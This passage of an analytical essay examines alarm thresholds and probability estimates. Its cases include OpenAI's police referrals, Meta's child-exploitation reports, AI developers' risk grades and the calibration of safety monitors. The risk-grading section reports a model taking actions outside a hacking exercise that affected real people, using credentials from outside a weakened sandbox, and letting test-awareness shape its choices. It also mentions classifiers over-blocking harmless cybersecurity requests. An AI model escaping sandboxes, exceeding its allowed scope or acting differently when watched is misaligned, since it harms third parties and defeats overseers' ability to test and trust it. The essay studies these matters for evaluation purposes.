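Other old cases would make a better test. In March 2026, Solomon asked OpenAI to reconsider every message it had flagged in the past year for referral to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). Because the evidence in those cases is fixed, reviewers could give each one a probability and then apply both the old criteria and the new. The number of decisions that changed would measure how far the criteria had loosened. If the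 original reviewers had also recorded probabilities, comparing the two sets would show whether the estimates had risen too.

### Referrals and privacy

OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter, and did not say where the referrals went or how many led to arrests. The figure therefore doesn't show whether referrals rose after Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. The reports would need to include the number of accounts that reached human review to show the effect of looser criteria, since a growing user base or better detection would also produce more referrals.

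OpenAI said its referrals were disrupting violent plots, and linked to two news stories as evidence. One was about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says he is not guilty, and complains that OpenAI gave investigators what he had typed but not ChatGPT's replies. If he is innocent, he spent those 54 days in custody because of a false alarm. A company that gives proper weight to this kind of harm will need stronger evidence before reporting a user than one that considers only the deaths it might prevent.

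Geist makes a broader version of this objection, arguing that lower reporting standards would encourage companies to watch their users more closely and expose some of them to police investigations. He wants companies to disclose their standards and publish yearly totals of their reports to the authorities. Supporters of looser criteria can acknowledge these harms and still think a missed attack is far worse. But Geist's objection gets stronger as the threshold falls. If OpenAI lowered its threshold from 2% to 1% and its estimates were calibrated, at least 98 in 100 of the newly referred users would be people who weren't going to attack anyone.

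So far the most visible consequences for OpenAI have come from its failure to report the Tumbler Ridge shooter. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April for not alerting the police (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). British Columbia sued the company in California in September (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). Edelson PC, a law firm hoping to represent the families, asks in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* whether OpenAI's policies had accounted for the risk of not reporting "or only the risk of over-reporting". A company facing such lawsuits has an obvious reason to give missed reports more weight relative to unnecessary ones.

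OpenAI can become more cautious without claiming that anyone is more dangerous. For example, as one of its October measures, it is restricting practical information about weapons for users it believes are under 18, even if they show no sign of violent intent.

Neither Canadian nor American law required OpenAI to report Van Rootselaar. American law lets companies disclose messages in an emergency but doesn't require it, whereas the European Union requires large platforms to tell the authorities about serious threats to life. Van Dort proposes an American duty to send serious threats to a tip line, where experts would decide which ones the police should see. Her model is the existing system for child exploitation, which operates on a much larger scale. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to that system in the first half of 2026.

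### How heavier fines can make reports less useful

*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), by the economist Előd Takáts, explains how a duty to report money laundering can defeat its own purpose. Banks watch their customers' transactions and report suspicious ones to the government, which uses the reports to choose what to investigate. A bank can't be certain which transactions are criminal, and the government can't see how suspicious each one looked to the bank. If the bank fails to report a transaction that turns out to be laundering, it may have to pay a fine.

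In a simplified version, a report costs the bank c, and each laundering case it fails to report costs it F on average, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If the probability of laundering is p, the bank saves money by reporting when

pF ≥ c, which is the same as p ≥ c/F.

A heavier fine therefore lowers the bank's alarm threshold. Suppose the bank has 1,000 doubtful transactions. It estimates a 60% chance of crime for 50 of them, 10% for another 150 and 1% for the other 800, and these estimates are well calibrated. Each report costs $20. The government has enough staff to investigate 100 reports and picks them at random, because they all look alike.

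| Average fine per miss | Bank's threshold | Reports | Share criminal | Criminal cases investigated, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 20% | 50 | 60% | 30 |
| $400 | 5% | 200 | 22.5% | 22.5 |
| $4,000 | 0.5% | 1,000 | 5.3% | 5.3 |

With the heaviest fine, the bank reports everything and the government catches the fewest criminals. The bank also has no reason to keep examining transactions, since it would report them whatever it found. Fines can also be too light. If a miss cost the bank less than about $33 on average, it wouldn't report even the most suspicious group. Takáts recommended reducing excessive fines and charging banks a fee for each report, which would raise c.

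The bank's estimates are the same in every row of the table. Blame can therefore ruin a set of reports just by lowering the threshold, without inflating the estimates as a wet bias would.

The damage also depends on the reports looking alike. If the bank marked each report with its group, the government could investigate all 50 of the strongest reports and 50 from the next group, and would find 35 criminal cases on average. The 800 weakest reports would do little harm because investigators could ignore them.

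### Meta's reports of child exploitation

American companies must report apparent child sexual exploitation to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC forwards the reports to police forces, including specialist task forces in the United States. The REPORT Act of 2024 extended the duty to child sex trafficking and the enticement of children. It also raised the maximum fine for a first failure to report from $150,000 to $850,000 for the largest companies, and to $600,000 for the rest. Companies still don't have to search for such material.

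Meta sent nearly 11 million reports in 2025, more than half of all the reports the CyberTipline received, according to The Washington Times (2026). Investigators have testified that many of its tips were "junk". In a March 2026 letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, NCMEC described problems with the consistency and quality of nearly 1.2 million of Meta's reports on enticement and trafficking, many of which the police couldn't pursue. The summary in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* also lists duplicates, violent material unrelated to children, and false positives from a classifier that estimates users' ages. NCMEC added that Meta's reporting had improved.

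Meta (2026) replied in May that its enticement reports had surged from 2024, "driven in part by the U.S. REPORT Act". This is the most direct evidence that the law increased reporting, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the fines. Requiring companies to report enticement should increase those reports even if the fine stays the same. Meta had also expanded its scanning of Instagram. It said this temporarily produced many duplicate reports in mid-2025, a problem it says it has fixed.

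The reply also says that in September 2025, Meta and NCMEC made reports easier to tell apart by introducing a lower-priority type for sexualised conversations without aggravating factors. NCMEC was supposed to pass these to the task forces for information only. In January 2026, Meta discovered that a coding error at NCMEC was sending them directly to the task forces as ordinary reports. According to Meta, fixing the error cut the number of reports without abuse images or videos that reached the task forces by about 45%.

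If that figure is right, Meta had already marked nearly half of these reports as less urgent, and investigators saw them because of someone else's software. Meta had an interest in pointing this out, and it still chose to file the reports. The error also can't explain complaints about anything before September 2025, because the new report type didn't exist yet.

NCMEC's letter also criticized Meta for missed cases, saying the company had failed on 11 occasions to escalate a child's suicidal thoughts. Meta answered that NCMEC had asked it to concentrate its suicide reports on the most urgent cases. If so, Meta raised its reporting threshold at NCMEC's request, and NCMEC then blamed it for not escalating some cases, although it isn't clear whether the higher threshold caused those 11 failures.

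### How well the model fits

Takáts's model fits part of this history. Penalties rose, Meta's enticement reports surged, and investigators complained that they couldn't use many of them. The routing error also sent weak reports to the same queue as strong ones, which matches the model's key assumption. Fixing the error reduced the load on investigators without requiring Meta to withhold any reports.

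But Microsoft, Google, Discord and X all filed fewer reports after the same law passed, according to Axios' *Blackburn presses Big Tech on REPORT Act compliance* (2025). One possible reason is that the American law punishes only a company that knows about exploitation and deliberately fails to report it, so a company could reduce its risk by looking less hard. Takáts's bank, by contrast, can be fined for any laundering it fails to report. The declines may also have more innocent explanations. Meta says its own total fell in 2024 largely because it began grouping copies of viral images into single reports, even as its enticement reports rose sharply.

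The model's main prediction, that investigators catch fewer offenders, is still untested here. Testing it would require knowing the share of reports that led to an investigation before and after the Act, ideally for each type of report.

Amazon's reports look more like the bottom row of the table. Its AI division sent over a million in 2025, mostly without human review. After a later human review, Amazon concluded that 99.6% were false positives and confirmed 4,376 as abuse material. NCMEC said that investigators could act on none of the reports because they didn't identify a suspect or a location. Even the correct reports therefore did little to protect children. This fits defensive reporting, but a company that automatically forwarded every match without considering fines could have produced the same result.

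Grassley's inquiry, which he opened in April 2026, put the opposite pressure on companies by making poor reports embarrassing, much as Takáts's fee would make them expensive. Roblox, a gaming platform, said it was changing its reporting threshold to send fewer reports that nobody could act on, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech’s Feet to the Fire*. Amazon introduced human review for material it finds on the public web and withdrew its false positives. Meta changed its process to ensure that the conduct it reports meets the legal threshold.

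The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* quotes NCMEC's finding that the companies' reporting had "significantly improved" by August. NCMEC credited Senator Grassley, but Meta's lower-priority report type and the routing repair came before his inquiry. Some of the other repairs were small. Meta fixed one fault that had produced about 3,900 duplicates in 2025, out of nearly 11 million reports.

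### Disputed ages

Meta's age classifier is the most likely source of an inflated estimate in either case. It predicts a user's age from signals such as profile information and activity. When someone in an exploitation investigation claims to be an adult but the classifier predicts that they are a child, Meta sends NCMEC a report. Investigators told Meta that its reports didn't adequately explain why it thought the user was a child, so they couldn't get a judge's permission to request more records.

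Meta responded by adding users' profile descriptions and at least 30 messages of conversation to its text-based reports. Since December 2025 it has also labelled cases "Age Assertion Discrepancy" when the classifier suggests the user is a child, the user claims to be an adult, and nothing in the conversation or profile contradicts that claim.

A low threshold produces many false alarms even when the probability estimates are calibrated, so the false positives that NCMEC complained about don't show that Meta's classifier overstates the chance that a user is a child. To check whether it does, researchers would need to compare its scores with users' verified ages. To find out whether the REPORT Act had any influence, they could run the versions from before and after the Act on the same accounts. If the scores matched but Meta had begun reporting lower-scoring users, only the threshold would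 have changed. If the newer version gave higher scores, researchers would still have to find out whether Meta had trained it to avoid missing children or had given it better data.

The new label shows investigators that the evidence about a user's age conflicts, but they still don't learn how likely the user is to be a child.

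## How developers and evaluators report the risk of AI models

AI developers also label their own models. Before releasing a powerful model, a developer tests it for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and publishes the results in a *system card*. The developer's *safety framework* lists dangerous abilities and the safeguards each one requires. Some developers also publish *risk reports*, which assess all their models together. Outside evaluators examine some models before release, and developers often quote their findings.

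A framework's *capability threshold* is a level of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a known weapon. It defines an event, much as a hundredth of an inch of rain defines a wet day. The developer still has to estimate the probability that a model has reached that level and set a separate alarm threshold, the probability at which it will add safeguards.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 includes many biology tests. A model reaches Anthropic's CB-1 capability threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training obtain and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. On virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, compared with an expert average of 0.221. It did badly at designing DNA that evades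 screening by DNA synthesis companies, meeting every criterion for only 1 of 10 pathogens.

Experts also tried to plan attacks with the model's help and rated that help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third rated its help 0. Anthropic concluded that the model "may cross" the threshold, without saying how likely that was, and applied the safeguards that a model over the threshold would need.

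### Adding safeguards before the danger is established

In a *precautionary classification*, a developer applies stronger safeguards because it can't rule out a danger. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections against theft of the model and its use for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. Its policy required the protections unless the company had established that a model was far enough below the relevant capability threshold. Anthropic also wanted to practise using the protections before they became necessary, and said it might remove them if further tests showed Opus 4 was below the threshold.

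OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and run commands. OpenAI treated it as having "High capability" in biology and chemistry, which the company defines as being able to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could do this, and called its decision precautionary. It later used almost the same wording for gpt-5-thinking. An OpenAI employee quoted by Fortune (2025) thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release ChatGPT agent without such safeguards.

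The threshold formula can justify adding safeguards to a model that probably doesn't need them. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has reached a capability threshold, and that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would be 50 times as bad as adding them to a harmless one. The developer should then add safeguards at any probability above 1/51, or about 2%. The 10% estimate is already above that, so the developer doesn't need to inflate it to justify the safeguards.

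A rule of acting whenever danger can't be ruled out must have a cut-off in practice, since no test can bring the probability of danger to zero and the rule would otherwise apply to every model. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) notes that the company's previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require the protections. The probability that Sonnet 3.7 was dangerous was presumably below the level Anthropic was willing to accept, and the probability for Opus 4 was above it, but the company published neither the probabilities nor the level.

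Without those numbers, a change of classification is hard to interpret. According to *ChatGPT Agent*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, the agent performed similarly to earlier models such as o3, which OpenAI had not classified as High. OpenAI may have become more cautious, so the same estimate now led to stronger safeguards. But OpenAI also listed the agent's command-line access and wider reach among the new risks, so it may also have thought the agent more dangerous than its test scores suggested.

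### When a precaution becomes a finding

Both companies distinguished what they knew about their models from the precautions they had decided to take, but readers didn't always notice. Semafor's headline *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) presented OpenAI's precaution as a finding. A reader of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, was "slightly confused" about the difference between a model reaching ASL-3 and being treated as if it had.

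Anthropic later failed to clearly separate its estimate from its cautious decision in the Mythos 5.1 system card. In the summary, it judged that the model "has CB-1 capabilities". In the body, it wrote that it was difficult to be fully confident whether a model passes the threshold, and that it had "conservatively treated" earlier, weaker models as if they did. Someone who reads only the summary could mistake a cautious decision for a confident estimate.

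The table compares these judgments with two others about Anthropic's recent models. None of the five comes with a probability.

| Case | Judgment in words | Threshold | Reason given | Is the estimate distinct from the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, weapons | Need for safeguards "not yet determined" | A level of help with weapons | Not shown to be far enough below the threshold; practice | Yes |
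| ChatGPT agent, biology | No "definitive evidence" | Meaningful help to a novice | Precaution | Yes |
| Mythos 5.1, known weapons | "Has" the capability in the summary, "may cross" in the body | Significant help to people with basic training | Earlier models treated the same way | Only in the body |
| Mythos 5.1, automated AI research | "Not close" to replacing researchers | Replacing all researchers, or dramatically faster progress | Neither condition observed | Partly |
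| Mythos 5.1, misalignment | "Low" risk | None stated with the grade | More uncertainty after recent incidents | No |

### From "very low" to "low"

The last row of the table concerns *misalignment*, the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions. Anthropic grades the risk that this leads to catastrophe in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) graded it "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 nearly the same grade. In April 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models", so the grade stayed at "very low" even though the estimate rose.

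In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its system card for Claude Mythos 5, which had given the alignment risk as "low" although the body of the card gave it as "very low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, still described Mythos 5's risk as very low. Three weeks later, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had raised its overall grade to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

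One such incident occurred when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and the model's usual cyber safeguards turned off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

Anthropic attributed the higher grade to "increased uncertainty". Uncertainty can raise the estimate of a small probability, so the higher grade doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic added a margin for caution. Suppose a company is sure that the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000. After an incident, it thinks there is a 10% chance that the true figure is 1 in 100. Its overall estimate rises to about 11 in 10,000.

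It is hard to see what would bring Anthropic's risk grade back down. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a test in which Anthropic deliberately weakened a *sandbox*, the closed environment in which a model works. Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. Yet Mythos 5.2's risk is graded "low", which is worse than the "very low" Mythos 5 had at release. Anthropic may not have known the 39% figure when it graded Mythos 5, and the grade depends on much more than one test.

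The newer model may also behave well because it suspects it is being tested. In Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, a judge model found that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company hardly estimates how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A good test result should therefore lower the risk estimate by less than it otherwise would, but nobody can calculate how much less.

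A grade of "low risk" can also combine how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes a certain type of hidden misalignment as "very unlikely", which is a claim about probability alone. It also describes the "expected harm" from known misalignment as low, which depends on severity too. An overall grade that draws on both claims therefore can't serve as a probability estimate, and it mixes risk assessment with the value judgments of risk management.

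Safeguards also complicate the grades, because blocking requests about weapons affects the chance of an attack. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic judged the risk of a catastrophe from known chemical and biological weapons to be low with its safeguards in place. The CB-1 classification describes what the model could do without them. A model can therefore have CB-1 capabilities and still pose a low risk with safeguards.

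### Who gains from a higher or lower estimate

Outside evaluators have a reason to overstate risks, because they may be blamed for a disaster if they miss a danger but may never be proved wrong if they warn about a harmless model. When a developer adds safeguards after a warning and no attack follows, the safeguards may have worked or may not have been needed.

Developers have a reason to understate their models' risks, because safeguards cost money and annoy customers. Anthropic acknowledged in the Mythos 5.1 card that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5.1, the general-use version of the same model, would block some harmless requests about cybersecurity "out of an abundance of caution". The next version blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, according to Pogorelec, and Anthropic says its safeguards are just as strong. If so, the classifiers got better at distinguishing harmful requests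 from harmless ones. Without outside tests, though, customers can't tell whether the classifiers improved or Anthropic loosened the threshold for blocking requests.

But a developer can also gain a good reputation from caution. *Risky Business*, by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, praised OpenAI for classifying ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence. An evaluator has some reason to be gentle if the developer can veto its review, and it may also need the developer's permission to test the next model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report under terms that allowed the company to veto or redact the review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic redacted nothing and that the reviewers changed none of their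 conclusions. The reviewers also expect different terms in future.

The natural way to check a developer's judgment for bias is to compare it with an outsider's judgment of the same model. METR and Anthropic both assessed whether Mythos 5.1 could automate AI research. Anthropic thought the model was not close to replacing its researchers, and METR thought it was likely unable to fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks. Their agreement is limited evidence against bias, because METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with an Anthropic employee. METR also said it was not checking whether the model had crossed any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

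Where METR questioned Anthropic's figures, it thought they were too high. It suspected that Anthropic's technical staff had overestimated when they said Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic had already discounted this estimate itself, putting the overall speed-up in its progress below twofold. A developer that always played down its models' abilities would report figures that were too low.

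METR (2026) thought Mythos 5.2 probably could not fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. It wrote this in September, before finishing a fuller study of Anthropic's research. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who reviews system cards at length, reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR's fuller study later estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic had checked whether AI had caused a sustained doubling of its pace. Mowshowitz argues that the company should have treated Mythos 5.2 as crossing the threshold.

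An estimate of 1.9 is below 2, but only just. Suppose 1.9 is METR's median and there is a 5% chance that the true factor is above 3. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true factor is at least 2 is about 43%. (METR may also measure the speed-up differently from Anthropic, in which case the two numbers aren't directly comparable.)

In biology, Anthropic adds safeguards unless it can show that a model is far enough below the threshold, so a 43% chance of having crossed it would surely have been enough for a precautionary classification. For AI research, the company has treated the threshold as uncrossed until it observes the acceleration. It could defend this difference if needless precautions are more burdensome in AI research, or if missing an acceleration would do less harm than missing a weapons capability. But it would have to state these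 burdens and harms before anyone could judge whether the difference comes from sound reasoning or commercial pressure.

In two other cases, Anthropic made its assessments less favourable as new facts emerged. It changed a grade after the cybersecurity incidents, and it downgraded a February verdict after discovering that its biology classifiers had not been running on contractors' conversations for 11 months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Both early judgments were too optimistic, but ignorance explains them as well as self-interest does, and Anthropic published the corrections itself. None of these cases shows an outside evaluator overstating a danger.

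### Stating risk thresholds as probabilities

Anthropic's framework has moved towards judging overall risk. *Section 2*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview system card, explains that the version adopted in February 2026 puts less weight on whether a model has crossed each capability threshold. Overall risk is closer to what people care about, but assessing it depends more on the assessor's judgment. Mowshowitz writes that the assessments are "ultimately a function of vibes", although he thinks most of the resulting decisions are good.

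In one biology exercise with Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that people without the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the participants' work, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic decided that the model still fell short of CB-2, its higher threshold, which concerns new kinds of weapons. Mowshowitz agrees, but wants to know what number would have changed the decision.

A developer could set a *risk threshold*, a limit on the probability of a defined harm. For example, it might promise not to release a model if doing so would add more than 1 in 1,000 to the probability of an attack that kills a thousand people. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. It therefore recommends that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability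 thresholds, and for now rely mainly on capability thresholds when making decisions.

To be 95% confident that the chance of catastrophe is below 1 in 1,000 per release, a developer would need about 3,000 similar releases without a catastrophe. After thirty such releases, it could be 95% confident only that the chance is below about 9.5% per release. Releases also aren't similar, since each new model can do things that the last one couldn't.

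But nobody can check a word like "low" against outcomes either. *ChatGPT Agent* makes a similar point about OpenAI's security standard for High models, which is so vague that outsiders could hardly disprove a claim to have met it. With numbers, a reader could at least see that one assessor thinks a danger is ten times as likely as another does, or that an estimate rose between two reports while the grade stayed the same.

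A numerical limit also gives a developer's staff a strong reason to arrive at an estimate that permits release. If the limit is 1 in 1,000, they could report a risk of 1 in 1,100, and no record of outcomes would expose them. Having someone other than the developer produce the estimate would help. So would forecasting intermediate events that people can check within months, such as whether novices with the model's help complete a harmless laboratory task that uses the same skills, or whether outside testers get past the safeguards. Inaccurate forecasts of those events would be a reason to distrust the estimate of a catastrophe, though accurate ones wouldn't prove it right.

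### Whether precaution confuses the estimate with the decision

Precautionary classification is a correct use of an alarm threshold as long as the developer states its uncertainty. Anthropic and OpenAI did this in 2025 when they said they didn't know whether their models had crossed the capability threshold but were acting anyway. Anthropic's treatment of CB-2 in the Mythos 5.1 card is an even clearer example. The company concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold but still restricted access to some of its biology capabilities as a precaution.

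Confusion arises when people use a precautionary classification as evidence that a model has crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities partly because it was more capable than earlier models classified the same way. This is a sound reason to keep the safeguards, but it doesn't make the model more likely to have crossed the threshold, because the earlier classifications were also precautions.

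Anthropic also writes that it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold when the relevant safeguards are already in place. A better estimate wouldn't change the decision to use those safeguards, but it could change other decisions. A company deciding how many biologists should have access to a version with fewer safeguards, or how much to spend on preventing the model's theft, needs to know whether the chance that the model can help build a weapon is 5% or 95%.

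## Training monitors to give honest estimates

How a developer grades a monitor during training partly determines whether it can tell a 5% chance of harm from a 95% chance. Fine-tuning can teach a language model to keep its stated probability steady when the stakes change, but that probability can still be wrong. To get accurate probabilities, the developer needs a *training loss* (the penalty that training tries to reduce) that is lowest when the monitor's stated probability matches how often harm occurs.

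### Grading at one threshold or at all of them

Suppose the developer grades a monitor only on the decisions that follow from its reports, and the operator acts when the report q is at or above a threshold t. To put different thresholds on one scale, let the penalty be t for a false alarm and 1 − t for a miss. A miss is then (1 − t)/t times as bad as a false alarm, which is the ratio that makes t the right threshold.

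With the threshold t at 0.048, a session with a 6% chance of harm should set off an alarm. The monitor's expected loss is the same whether it reports 0.06, 0.5 or 0.99, because the operator acts in each case. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) describes this loss as proper but not strictly proper, meaning that the honest report minimizes the expected loss but other reports can too. Training on this loss could produce a good alarm at 0.048, but there would be no reason to trust the same reports if the operator later moved the threshold to 0.2.

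The developer can fix this by averaging the loss evenly over every threshold from 0 to 1. If the session is harmful, the monitor loses 1 − t at each threshold above its report, where the operator would have failed to act:

∫ (1 − t) dt, from t = q to t = 1, which equals (1 − q)²/2.

If the session is harmless, the monitor loses t at each threshold up to its report, where the operator would have acted needlessly:

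∫ t dt, from t = 0 to t = q, which equals q²/2.

These are half the squared errors in the Brier score. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) starts from this result. Reporting 0.99 for the session with a 6% chance of harm now scores badly, because it causes a needless alarm at every threshold between 0.06 and 0.99.

The logarithmic penalty comes from the same integrals with more weight on extreme thresholds. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) gives the weight as 1/(t(1 − t)), which turns the two results into −ln q and −ln(1 − q). The difference matters when harm is rare. The Brier score penalizes reporting 1% when the truth is 0.1% no more than reporting 50.9% when the truth is 50%. The logarithmic penalty is about 40 times as large for the first error as for the second, so it suits operators who care about very small probabilities. However, it is sensitive to wrong labels. If someone wrongly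 labels a session harmful after the monitor gave it a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful, that label adds as much penalty as 20 harmful sessions that the monitor rated at 50%.

### Undoing extra weight and artificial base rates

Developers often give harmful examples extra weight in training, or include a far higher share of them than real traffic contains, so that the monitor learns enough about them. With either choice, the monitor's raw output no longer estimates the probability that an example from real traffic is harmful.

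If each harmful example counts w times, the monitor learns to multiply the honest odds by w, as unequal blame can lead a rain forecaster to do. On the log-odds scale, with p as the honest probability and q as the report, this is a simple addition:

ln(q/(1 − q)) = ln(p/(1 − p)) + ln w.

To undo the weighting, the developer subtracts ln w from the monitor's log-odds. If the weight w is 20, the monitor reports 0.56 for a session with an honest probability of 0.06, and subtracting ln 20 (about 3.0) brings the estimate back to 0.06. If the developer leaves the weighting in, the operator should use a threshold of 0.5 instead of 0.048, because the weighting already accounts for how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

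Scores from a monitor trained with an artificial base rate need a similar correction. The corrected odds are the score's odds multiplied by the odds of harm in deployment and divided by the odds of harm in the training data. If only 1 case in 1,000 is harmful in deployment, a score of 0.9 from a monitor trained on half-harmful data falls to about 0.009, as in the LLaDA-Guard example. The score's odds are 9, the training odds are 1 and the deployment odds are 1/999, so the corrected odds are 9/999. A case would need a raw score of about 0.98 to reach a threshold of 0.048.

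This correction assumes that harmful cases look the same in training and deployment, and that harmless cases do too. It also requires the base rate, which is hard to measure when harm is rare. If reviewers read 3,000 random sessions and find three harmful ones, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.3%. The score of 0.9 would then stand for a probability between 0.002 and 0.026. The operator would still know not to act, because the whole range is below 0.048.

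Subtracting ln w is exact only if the monitor is flexible enough to multiply the odds by w for every kind of session. Giving harmful examples more weight may change how a simple probe distinguishes between sessions, and subtracting a constant can't undo that change.

### Recalibration on held-out data

A developer who doesn't know why the scores are off can still correct them by *recalibration*. This means setting aside labelled cases that the monitor never trained on, because it may have memorised its training examples, and fitting a formula that converts scores into frequencies. A common one is

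ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + b × ln(s/(1 − s)),

where s is the score and p the corrected probability. The number a removes a constant shift, such as one caused by extra weight on harmful examples. A value of b between 0 and 1 makes overconfident scores less extreme. Temperature scaling adjusts b but fixes a at zero, so it can't correct an artificial base rate. With enough labelled cases, the developer can drop the formula and fit any curve that rises with the score.

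Recalibration works only when new cases resemble the held-out ones. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small guard model and tested it on three benchmarks whose formats or safety policies were absent from its training. The model's expected calibration error averaged 0.30 without calibration. Temperature scaling, fitted on held-out cases in familiar formats, reduced this only to 0.18.

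### UniGuard's unequal penalty

Pham and colleagues reached 0.08 by adding a confidence penalty to the training loss. Their training data presents each safety case in several forms, such as a user's prompt and the log of an agent's actions. The penalty compares the guard's confidence in its verdict on one form with the average probability it gives to the correct label on other forms of the same case. The penalty is twice as large for overconfidence as for the same amount of underconfidence, with a tolerance of 0.05 in either direction. The reasoning is that a system can send an underconfident verdict to a human reviewer, while an overconfident mistake goes through without review.

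This design builds a judgment about how bad different errors are into the estimate, but it doesn't create a wet bias, because the penalty applies equally to "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts. Suppose the guard can't distinguish cases that deserve a confidence of 0.7 from equally common cases that deserve 0.9. If we ignore the tolerance, the penalty is lowest at a confidence of about 0.77, below the average of 0.80. A "safe" verdict then implies a 23% chance of harm instead of 20%, and an "unsafe" verdict implies 77% instead of 80%. Both estimates move towards 50%, as they would with hedging.

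An operator could get similar protection by leaving the estimate at 0.80 and sending more cases to reviewers. Pham and colleagues' main comparisons remove the whole penalty or replace it with another calibration method, so they don't show whether the unequal weights helped. The full penalty did make thresholds carry over better to the new benchmarks. With a cut-off meant to let the guard decide at least 80% of cases itself, the guard decided 73% to 78% of them with the penalty and 34% to 42% without it.

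### Rewards for honest confidence

Language models that reason before answering usually learn to do so through *reinforcement learning*, in which the model makes attempts and training reinforces those that earn a higher reward. The standard reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state a confidence q with each answer and changed the reward to

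c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and stating its honest confidence in it.

On questions that require combining facts from several documents, the new reward reduced the expected calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03, while accuracy was 62.1% instead of 63.0%. The improvement carried over only partly to six other datasets, where the average error was 0.21. That is much lower than the 0.46 under the standard reward, but still too large for an operator to accept the stated confidence as accurate.

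Penalizing squared error too heavily relative to the reward for correctness can make a model less accurate. If the squared error counts double, an answer with probability p of being correct, stated with honest confidence, has an expected reward of p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 0.5. The model can then do better by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of zero, which earns 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) observed this in practice in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. On the hardest questions in one set, a small model trained only for correctness got 21% right. When the squared error counted double, it got 10% right, and some answers became "Unknown" with a confidence of zero. It got 2% right with a logarithmic penalty and 20% with Damani and colleagues' original balance.

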